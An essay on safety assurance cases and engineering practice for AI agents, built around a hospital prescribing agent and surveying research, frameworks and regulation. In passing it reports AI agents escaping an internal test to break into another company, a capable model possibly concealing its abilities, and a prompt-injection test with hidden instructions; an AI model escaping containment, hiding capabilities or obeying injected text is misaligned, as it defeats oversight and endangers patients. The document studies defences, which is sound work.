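The hospital could estimate how likely red-teaming is to find a weakness by planting ten in a copy of the agent and counting how many the experts find. If they found six, their failure to find anything in the real agent would be only weak reassurance, and they might find an even smaller share of the weaknesses that nobody has thought of planting.

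Bloomfield and Rushby consider complacency and confirmation bias the main hazards in assurance. People who have spent a year building a system want the case to succeed, and each defeater they refute makes them more confident. A list of doubts from outside the team can help. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) classifies defeaters drawn from publicly available cases, though it hasn't yet been tested with users.

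Deciding in advance what will count as a pass also helps. Tan analysed part of an aircraft wing in a workflow that used AI for some steps. The calculated stresses looked good, but there wasn't enough evidence that they would stay the same with a finer grid. Tan followed rules fixed before the analysis and referred the question to engineering judgement instead of recording a pass. The hospital should treat a promising but incomplete test in the same way.

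### Deductive arguments in an open world

A deductive case is only as complete as the lists it relies on. If the hospital argues that it has dealt with every hazard, it needs a side-claim that it has found them all. Koopman doubts that anyone can support such a claim for a system that operates among the public.

*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes a crash in which another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard but hit her. It then lost track of her and pulled over, dragging her underneath. The company tried to portray this as a freak event that nobody could have foreseen. In another incident, many robotaxis stopped in the street because a concert elsewhere in the city had overloaded the phone network. Koopman and Widen point out that there may be very many such hazards, each too rare to appear before the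 cars enter service.

They therefore want to remove the words "in a given environment" from the definition of a safety case. A human driver can recognise that conditions have become unsuitable, but a driverless car has to recognise this itself, so its safety case must cover what happens when it leaves the conditions its designers planned for. Koopman (2025), in *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?*, also asks whether the usual definition is broken. He prefers an inductive case, in which the evidence shows that the system is probably safe but doesn't prove it, and the people who write the case allow for unknown risks and watch for early signs of them.

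Bloomfield and Rushby agree that engineers should watch for warning signs, but they reply that safety performance indicators test lesser claims, while the demand for indefeasibility applies to the critical ones. If a car keeps coming too close to pedestrians, engineers may have to correct a lesser claim while the critical claim, that the car won't hit anyone, still holds. If the problem also casts doubt on the critical claim, they conclude that the case was deficient and the standard was still right.

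This reply is consistent, but it doesn't help much when reviewers have to decide. They can judge only that they can't think of any information that would change their minds, and the robotaxi company could perhaps have said the same. Rushby (2017) himself wrote in earlier slides that we can't expect a case to prove its claim, because our knowledge of the world and the system is incomplete, so the overall argument is inductive. *Assurance 2.0* also allows inductive steps when they are absolutely necessary.

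The hospital can use both kinds of argument. Deduction suits the claim about routes to the ward, because the two alternatives cover every possibility and engineers can examine a small program completely. The claim that the test drafts resemble real ones is about an open world, so the hospital should label that step inductive and keep looking for counterexamples. If it called the whole case deductive, a hurried reviewer might assume that somebody had proved the resemblance.

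Koopman and Widen raise another objection, which applies to the top claim even if every step beneath it is sound. In their example, many people would reject cars that halved total road deaths but doubled pedestrian deaths. They therefore define acceptable safety as meeting a set of constraints, of which a limit on total risk is only one. The hospital's top claim would hold even if the one dangerous prescription each year always went to a patient with kidney failure. A further claim should limit the risk for each such group of patients.

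### Changing the form of the case for AI

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the classical safety case depends on a predictable system. Engineers specify the system, analyse its hazards, collect evidence and then leave the case largely alone until the next design change. But developers discover many of a modern AI model's abilities and weaknesses only after training. There may also be no agreed right answer to test against, and the supplier may change the model without the owner's consent.

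Lee and colleagues keep the structure of claims, arguments and evidence but widen what it can include. They add claims about what a model can or can't do, and constraints on what it may do. Their arguments include comparisons with an existing system and explanations of causes. They sort evidence into seven families, including field data, expert judgement and studies of a model's internal mechanisms. They also provide templates and reusable patterns for problems such as frequent updates. They illustrate the approach with an AI system that evaluates government tenders.

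The comparison pattern has the advantage of not requiring a perfect answer key. The hospital could claim that prescriptions written with the agent are no more dangerous than those doctors write by hand. But Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the existing system may never have been formally certified. If doctors' prescriptions had been harming ten patients a year, the agent could satisfy the claim and still harm ten times as many patients as the hospital's target allows.

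They also want the assurance case to change with the system. Software would feed test and monitoring results into it, an independent body would check it, and a registry would store each approved version. The software could mark evidence from older versions as out of date as soon as the model changed. However, a new model can also make a new kind of mistake, and then new test results aren't enough, because a person has to decide whether the argument still covers what can go wrong.

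### Safety cases for frontier models

Some researchers want the developers of the most capable general models, known as frontier models, to write safety cases too. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes how a case can inform major decisions, such as whether to build or release a system. It doesn't limit a case to one application, because many people will use a released model in open-ended ways. The supplier would then have to argue that the model is safe everywhere it is used, including hospital wards, offices and homes, and would be even less likely than a carmaker to identify every hazard.

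One way to avoid this is to argue that the model isn't capable of the harm in question. Lee and colleagues describe a template by Goemans and colleagues for arguing that a model lacks dangerous hacking abilities. The main evidence comes from tests of the model's abilities. If these tests are thorough, the argument is fairly strong, because a model that can't break into a computer can't do so in any application. But testers may miss an ability the model has, perhaps because they gave it too little time or the wrong tools. The template also isn't evidence about any particular model.

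The argument that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability stops working as models improve. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody could argue that those models lacked the ability to do so. An assurance case for them has to rest on safeguards and containment instead, so it needs the kind of evidence about isolation that was missing for OpenAI's sandboxes.

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) considers the new hazards of frontier models within a broader case that covers both the technology and the people and organisations around it. This avoids limiting the case to the model, but somebody still has to supply the evidence for each setting. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, Barrett and colleagues have also applied Assurance 2.0 to an AI safety case.

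*Safety cases for frontier AI* acknowledges that there is little direct evidence that safety cases make systems safer. Such evidence is hard to produce because serious accidents are rare and no one can run the same reactor or aircraft programme both with and without a safety case. Practitioners mostly consider the method effective, and it is a recognised best practice in Britain. Their opinion deserves some weight, but people who write safety cases for a living are as open to confirmation bias as people who build systems. A fairer test would be to plant faults in a set of cases and count how many the reviewers find.

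## What critical-systems engineers and AI engineers know and do

People who build the hospital's agent or judge its assurance case need to know how language models behave and how engineers get safe service from unreliable parts. In an October 2025 position paper, Bloomfield and Rushby claim that each profession has only part of this knowledge. Critical-systems engineers generally know the principles of dependability, but may not yet have considered how to apply them to systems that are mostly AI. AI engineers are often unaware of these principles and talk instead about alignment and trustworthiness.

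The paper is two pages long and cites no survey to support its claims about critical-systems engineers or AI engineers. Bloomfield and Rushby wrote in 2024 that they were "neither AI researchers nor developers", so the claim about AI engineers most needs checking.

### What AI practitioners knew about hazard analysis

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 people at six companies between June and August 2022 for *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*. All 30 worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning, so they probably knew more about hazard analysis than most of their colleagues, but they had no expertise in safety engineering. They looked for risks by reading about similar products, imagining best and worst cases, and testing whether a model treated some groups worse than others.

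The interviewer spent about five minutes explaining STPA, the method the hospital used to examine its controls, and another five on a second established method, FMEA (failure mode and effects analysis). In FMEA, a team lists the ways each part or step can fail, scores each failure for severity, likelihood and ease of detection, and multiplies the three scores to decide what to fix first. Many interviewees were already somewhat familiar with processes like FMEA, but parts of STPA were new to them. They strongly agreed that both methods would give their work a structure it lacked.

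This supports Bloomfield and Rushby, but the interviews predate ChatGPT, and only two of the 30 participants were engineers. An earlier study by Martelaro and colleagues, which Rismani and colleagues cite, had only eight participants. It concluded that existing hazard analysis tools can't readily support machine learning, and that teams underestimate the effort needed to make such systems robust.

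### How teams keep their agents under control

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. The survey responses included 86 about agents in production or in a pilot. Reliability was the teams' biggest difficulty, and they dealt with it mainly by restricting the agent and checking its work. Few of the teams interviewed tried to improve the model itself, and 14 of the 20 used models exactly as supplied.

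Much of what they did would be familiar to an engineer of critical systems.

| What teams did | Principle it resembles |
|---|---|
| One agent could read production systems and write bug reports, but engineers made the changes | Least privilege |
| An interface hid the details of the production system from the agent | Partitioning |
| Rule-based checks examined changes in a sandbox before they went live | A guard outside the model |
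| In 68% of deployed agents, a person stepped in after at most ten steps | Limits on damage |
| Agents served employees first, where mistakes mattered less | Staged release |

These teams had worked out several of the principles themselves or borrowed them from ordinary software engineering, even if they used other names. So it is too strong to say that AI engineers don't know the principles.

AI engineers seem to have made less progress on assurance. None of the 13 main findings that Pan and colleagues present concerns hazard analysis, a tolerable failure rate or failures that several checks share. Three-quarters of the teams interviewed had no fixed set of test cases and relied on user feedback, monitoring and side-by-side trials of two versions. Teams also put the quality of the agent's work ahead of security, although 69% of the surveyed agents retrieved confidential data. An engineer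 from one of these teams might well have a dose checker and a pharmacist check the hospital's drafts without asking whether both miss errors in the same ones.

The respondents came largely from AI events and the researchers' own networks. Some results are based on few answers, with only 31 people answering the question about evaluation methods. Teams that had never put an agent into service are also missing, and they may have been less careful.

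### What agent developers publish

Published documents give a worse impression than the interviews. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. It looked for eight kinds of safety information about each agent and found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries. For 25 agents, the developer disclosed no results from internal safety tests. Only four agents had a safety document about the agent itself and not just the underlying model. Nine had a documented sandbox or virtual machine, and four that ran autonomously had no documented way to stop them.

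The researchers used only public information and didn't test the agents, so an empty entry doesn't prove that a protection is missing. They gave developers four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 offered substantive comments. A developer may have excellent evidence that it keeps private, but that evidence can't help a hospital decide whether to buy the agent.

### Developers' risk frameworks

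The developers of the most capable models also publish frontier safety frameworks, which are policies for assessing and controlling severe risks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most frameworks focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, on cyberattacks, and on advanced autonomous behaviour. Many include threat modelling, red-teaming and tests for dangerous capabilities.

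*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the 12 would score 54%.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score if a company copied the best practice on every criterion |
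|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment of risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation of risks | 17% | 39% |

The companies' weakest points include the steps that the hospital's whole argument depends on. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, and several used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Most scored near zero for searching for risks outside the familiar categories. Seven of the 12 scored zero for involving internal auditors.

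Stelling and colleagues scored what the documents promise, and a company may do more or less than it promises. They also used a benchmark that one of them had helped write. They concede that low scores may be natural in a young field, but the 54% figure shows companies could do much better by copying each other.

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine developers on evidence collected up to 3 June. For their safety frameworks, Anthropic got a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C−. The other five got grades from D to F. The reviewers complained that even the fuller frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to make decisions. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that only five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey, and that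 the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk. The grades are informed judgements by seven reviewers, some of whom are prominent campaigners.

The ratings also don't show that the companies are ignorant of safety principles. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development on their own if they approach a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. A company that wrote such a pledge understood the principle, even if it later withdrew the pledge. Competition explains these changes better than ignorance does, and training in safety engineering would not reverse them.

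### The missing guards of 2024

In December 2024, Bloomfield and Rushby reported that none of the company or national frameworks they had examined mentioned guards, diversity or defence in depth. The frameworks relied on weak evidence such as red-teaming, and on adjusting the model when something went wrong, which Bloomfield and Rushby compared to a fox guarding the henhouse. They made an exception for the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal.

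That finding describes the documents of its time and would need rechecking against the frameworks of 2026. Practice, at least, has changed. The Future of Life Institute gives some credit to Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which screen a model's inputs and outputs, and to Google DeepMind's commitments on monitoring. The classifiers are guards in the sense used here, but they are also learned models, so engineers can't assure them as they could a small conventional program. OpenAI's two layers of network controls, which it introduced after the attack on Hugging Face, are defence in depth. The reviewers of 2026 mostly asked for measurable thresholds, independent auditors and someone with the power to stop a release.

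### AI researchers who use safety engineering

Some AI researchers have deliberately adopted the older methods. *Beyond the ML Model* (2023) applied both FMEA and STPA to the development of text-to-image models. It analysed three scopes, including how a model fits into a product alongside other models. It used the standard procedures without adapting them to find social and ethical risks.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (February 2026) uses ideas from safety-critical engineering to measure how reliable agents are. It separates reliability into consistency, robustness to small changes, predictability, and safety, which here means a limit on how severe failures can be. By these measures, reliability hardly improved over 24 months of model releases, although accuracy improved. The paper doesn't cover models released since it appeared. An engineer would want to know about these four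 properties before relying on a component, and an average benchmark score doesn't show most of them.

Together with the STPA studies and safety cases described in earlier sections, this work shows that AI engineers can find the principles if they look for them. But a few papers by people interested in safety engineering don't show how many of the thousands of developers who build agents for a living do look.

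### What critical-systems engineers have worked out about AI

The other half of the claim is harder to test because the best evidence comes from standards and guidance, which record what a committee could agree on rather than what most engineers know.

Ladkin (2024) explains in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* that the techniques in the IEC 61508 standard don't handle software whose internal workings nobody can analyse. Statistical methods might help in theory, but safety engineers disagree about using them to evaluate such software. In 2024, two international standards bodies published ISO/IEC TR 5469, a document on AI and functional safety that gives guidance but contains no requirements. Ladkin points out that courts treat even this kind of guidance as a sign of how the profession thinks things should be done, so the lack of requirements may matter less there.

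The document describes an AI component as a model, which holds knowledge, and an algorithm, which consults the model, for example to make a prediction. Engineers can often handle the algorithm with existing methods, so most of the difficulty is in the model. Ladkin objects that this description doesn't fit some systems that engineers have already built. In the early 2000s, NASA flew a modified F-15 fighter with a neural network in its flight controls, which helped the pilot keep control if some control surfaces failed. Its controller sends commands to the aircraft's actuators and doesn't make predictions. The objection is weaker because the document gives prediction only as an example of what an algorithm might produce.

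The F-15 also shows that critical-systems engineers thought about learned components long before language models existed. According to Ladkin, researchers at the time verified such controllers by simulating them across the whole range of conditions they might meet. This is feasible when the inputs are a modest number of physical measurements, but the hospital can't simulate every note a doctor might write.

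Industry-specific guidance has the same limitation. F3269-17, the guideline for unmanned aircraft, recommends runtime guards, and UL 4600 requires developers of autonomous products to measure safety in service. Both help with a learned component that has a fixed job, such as flying or driving. The layers of control in a nuclear plant can help engineers decide where to put an AI component, but not how to assess it. Ladkin says the AI he discusses does not include large language models.

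Engineers of critical systems have done serious work on AI, but most of it concerns trained components that each do one task. Bloomfield and Rushby's phrase "may not yet have considered" seems fair for a general-purpose model that drafts prescriptions and could also write a discharge letter.

### Why the gap persists

Part of the trouble is vocabulary. Besides the different meanings of "safety", Khlaaf found that AI papers often use "hazard", "risk" and "threat" interchangeably. If the hospital's AI developers list "wrong dose" as a risk, its safety engineer will ask how likely and how severe the harm is, but the developers may not have intended to estimate either. Rismani and colleagues' interviewees described a similar problem within their own companies. One product manager said that sociologists start from harm, while engineers often think in terms of failure.

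Training is another cause. Khlaaf describes separate communities whose members rely on unwritten knowledge, so AI researchers who borrow a method may miss the conditions for using it. Her example is FMEA, which she considers unsuitable for AI because it assumes random hardware failures. That seems too strict if a team uses FMEA only to prompt questions, as many of the interviewed practitioners wanted to. But her objection is a good reason not to trust the scores that teams get by multiplying FMEA ratings.

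Speed and incentives matter at least as much as knowledge. Product teams earn credit for launches, and several of the practitioners said that risk work gets in the way. One research manager described having a month to build a dataset for testing a product against misuse. Kroll and colleagues identify a "permanent rush culture" as one of the conditions that have preceded disasters in other industries, and they think it is widespread in information technology.

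It is often unclear who has to answer for a failure. One program manager told Rismani and colleagues that teams were setting their own standards of fairness without guidance, and asked, "If I'm wrong, am I liable?" Kroll and colleagues argue that much current practice pushes responsibility for safety onto front-line developers and end users, who can't change the overall design. The law may be starting to shift some of that responsibility back to companies. The Future of Life Institute reports a growing number of lawsuits against companies such as OpenAI and Google over suicides in which chatbots allegedly encouraged self-harm.

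Laws can also reward vagueness. California's SB-53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it's still legally unclear what counts as a violation. A developer that promises to pause at a stated threshold runs a greater legal risk than one that says it "may consider" a pause, because the vaguer commitment is very hard to break.

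A builder who knows all the principles still needs evidence about the model, and suppliers provide little. Staufer and colleagues explain that neither a company that sells tools for building agents nor its customer has the information to write the whole assurance case, because the company can't foresee every use and the customer can't inspect how the underlying model behaves.

Independent testers can supply some of the missing evidence. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, most public data on model safety comes from the developers' own tests. The start-up Gray Swan launched a public tracker in December 2026 to collect independent results. In one test, attackers hid instructions in material the model had to read. Within 15 attempts, they succeeded 2.3% of the time against the most resistant model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and 94.3% of the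 time against the least resistant, an open model from Nvidia. Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations itself, though it also develops benchmarks with Nvidia.

The hospital should use such results when it chooses a supplier, since the difference is large. But it can't take 2.3% as the rate at which referral letters will mislead its agent, because that rate depends on who writes the letters and how hard they try to mislead it.

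### Regulating systems or models

Bloomfield and Rushby want governments to regulate the deployed system in its setting, not only the model. They would encourage developers to add system-level assurance cases to model cards, the short documents that describe a model's intended use and performance. They also want regulators to concentrate on systems that work with people and are only a little more capable than those of 2025. They consider the attention given to speculative existential threats a distraction that amounts to regulatory capture.

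American legislators have mostly taken the opposite approach. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills before Congress in December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. One, the MONITOR Act, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

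A regulator can't learn from evaluating the model whether the hospital's pharmacists have enough time to read each draft. But regulating only deployed systems would have missed the July attack on Hugging Face, which came from a test inside OpenAI before any customer was involved. The attack is also hard to classify as either an everyday failure or a catastrophic one, because unusually capable agents got out through an ordinary mistake in a shared package service. Governments need some control over both models and deployed systems. Bloomfield and Rushby's proposal is best read as a claim that legislators are neglecting system-level rules.

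### Interfaces for outside checks

Bloomfield and Rushby also ask suppliers for interfaces that let customers obtain assurance evidence and attach their own checks. This looks like the easiest remedy, because much of the technology already exists. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined, 20 supported the same open protocol for connecting tools, and 7 of the 13 business platforms described ways for customers to set up guardrails.

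The evidence is harder to get. The hospital would like an exact version number on every answer, notice before any change, and the measured rates of particular errors, such as invented allergies. A supplier has reason not to publish those rates, since published weaknesses help attackers and competitors, and the rates might become evidence in a lawsuit. It could share them privately with customers who build high-risk applications, but the hospital would still have to repeat the important tests on its own patients.

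### Mixed teams and the people who doubt them

Bloomfield and Rushby want AI developers and safety engineers to work together. The analysis itself needn't take long. In *Beyond the ML Model*, the lead researcher spent 10 to 12 hours applying one method to one scope, so all six analyses took 60 to 72 hours. That total excludes the earlier interviews and workshops, and the time of three colleagues who gave feedback. If the hospital used STPA on three scopes, it might spend 36 hours, or about 2% of the 1,750 hours a year that a pharmacist would need to judge every blocked draft. A larger system can take far longer, as in Google's five-month pilot on service reliability.

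Many of the practitioners who liked the methods doubted that their companies would adopt them. One product manager told Rismani and colleagues that the processes were so far from the engineering culture that companies would need "an entirely new type of person". Others wanted concrete evidence that STPA worked before they would try to reorganise teams around it. This is reasonable, because the studies described earlier seldom compare what STPA finds with what a good team would have found without it.

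Some of the objections concern the methods themselves. Practitioners asked how anyone could analyse a language model with no defined application. An ethicist said that a diagram of controls has to replace social phenomena with simplified stand-ins, which will always be inadequate. Rismani and colleagues add that neither method can determine whether a technology is good for society. The first objection largely doesn't apply to the hospital, because it knows what its agent is for. The others limit what the analysis can settle, but they don't make it less useful for finding an out-of-date weight. All these opinions, including the favourable ones, followed a five-minute introduction to each method.

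Older industries improved by learning from accidents, but Stelling and colleagues warn that some AI harms could be irreversible or global, and that a capable model might conceal what it can do. This limits how much engineers can borrow from aviation's experience. It is also a reason to analyse hazards earlier, which the older methods were designed to do.

A mixed team also needs some power. Kroll and colleagues recommend senior safety posts and incentives for "curmudgeons", meaning pathologically critical thinkers. If an AI company judges a safety engineer by the number of launches she approves, she will soon put launches ahead of safety. Rismani and colleagues observe that safety engineering succeeded in medical devices and cars alongside changes in regulation and organisation.

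### Making the architecture compulsory

Bloomfield and Rushby want governments to encourage or require features such as external monitoring, diversity, partitioning and fail-safe mechanisms in high-risk applications. This would help most where failures mainly harm people other than the customer, because the company then has less reason to spend money on these features. But the teams that Pan and colleagues studied restricted their agents without such a law, because unreliable agents were useless to them.

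The delay from checking would often be a minor problem. Among the deployed agents surveyed, 66% could take minutes or longer to respond, which leaves enough time for a conventional check and sometimes for a person to review the output. Staff time and false alarms would be bigger problems, judging by the hospital's figures.

The more serious objection is that companies would install whatever satisfied the inspector. Kroll and colleagues warn of symbolic compliance and easily gamed standards. If the law required only "an independent monitor", the hospital could comply by asking a second language model to approve each draft. The second model would share many of the first one's mistakes, and managers might use its approval to justify employing fewer pharmacists. A better rule would require the hospital to state which hazards each check covers, and to test all the checks together on drafts known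 to be dangerous and report how many get through. Inspectors would need more skill to enforce this rule, and few people now know both fields well enough.
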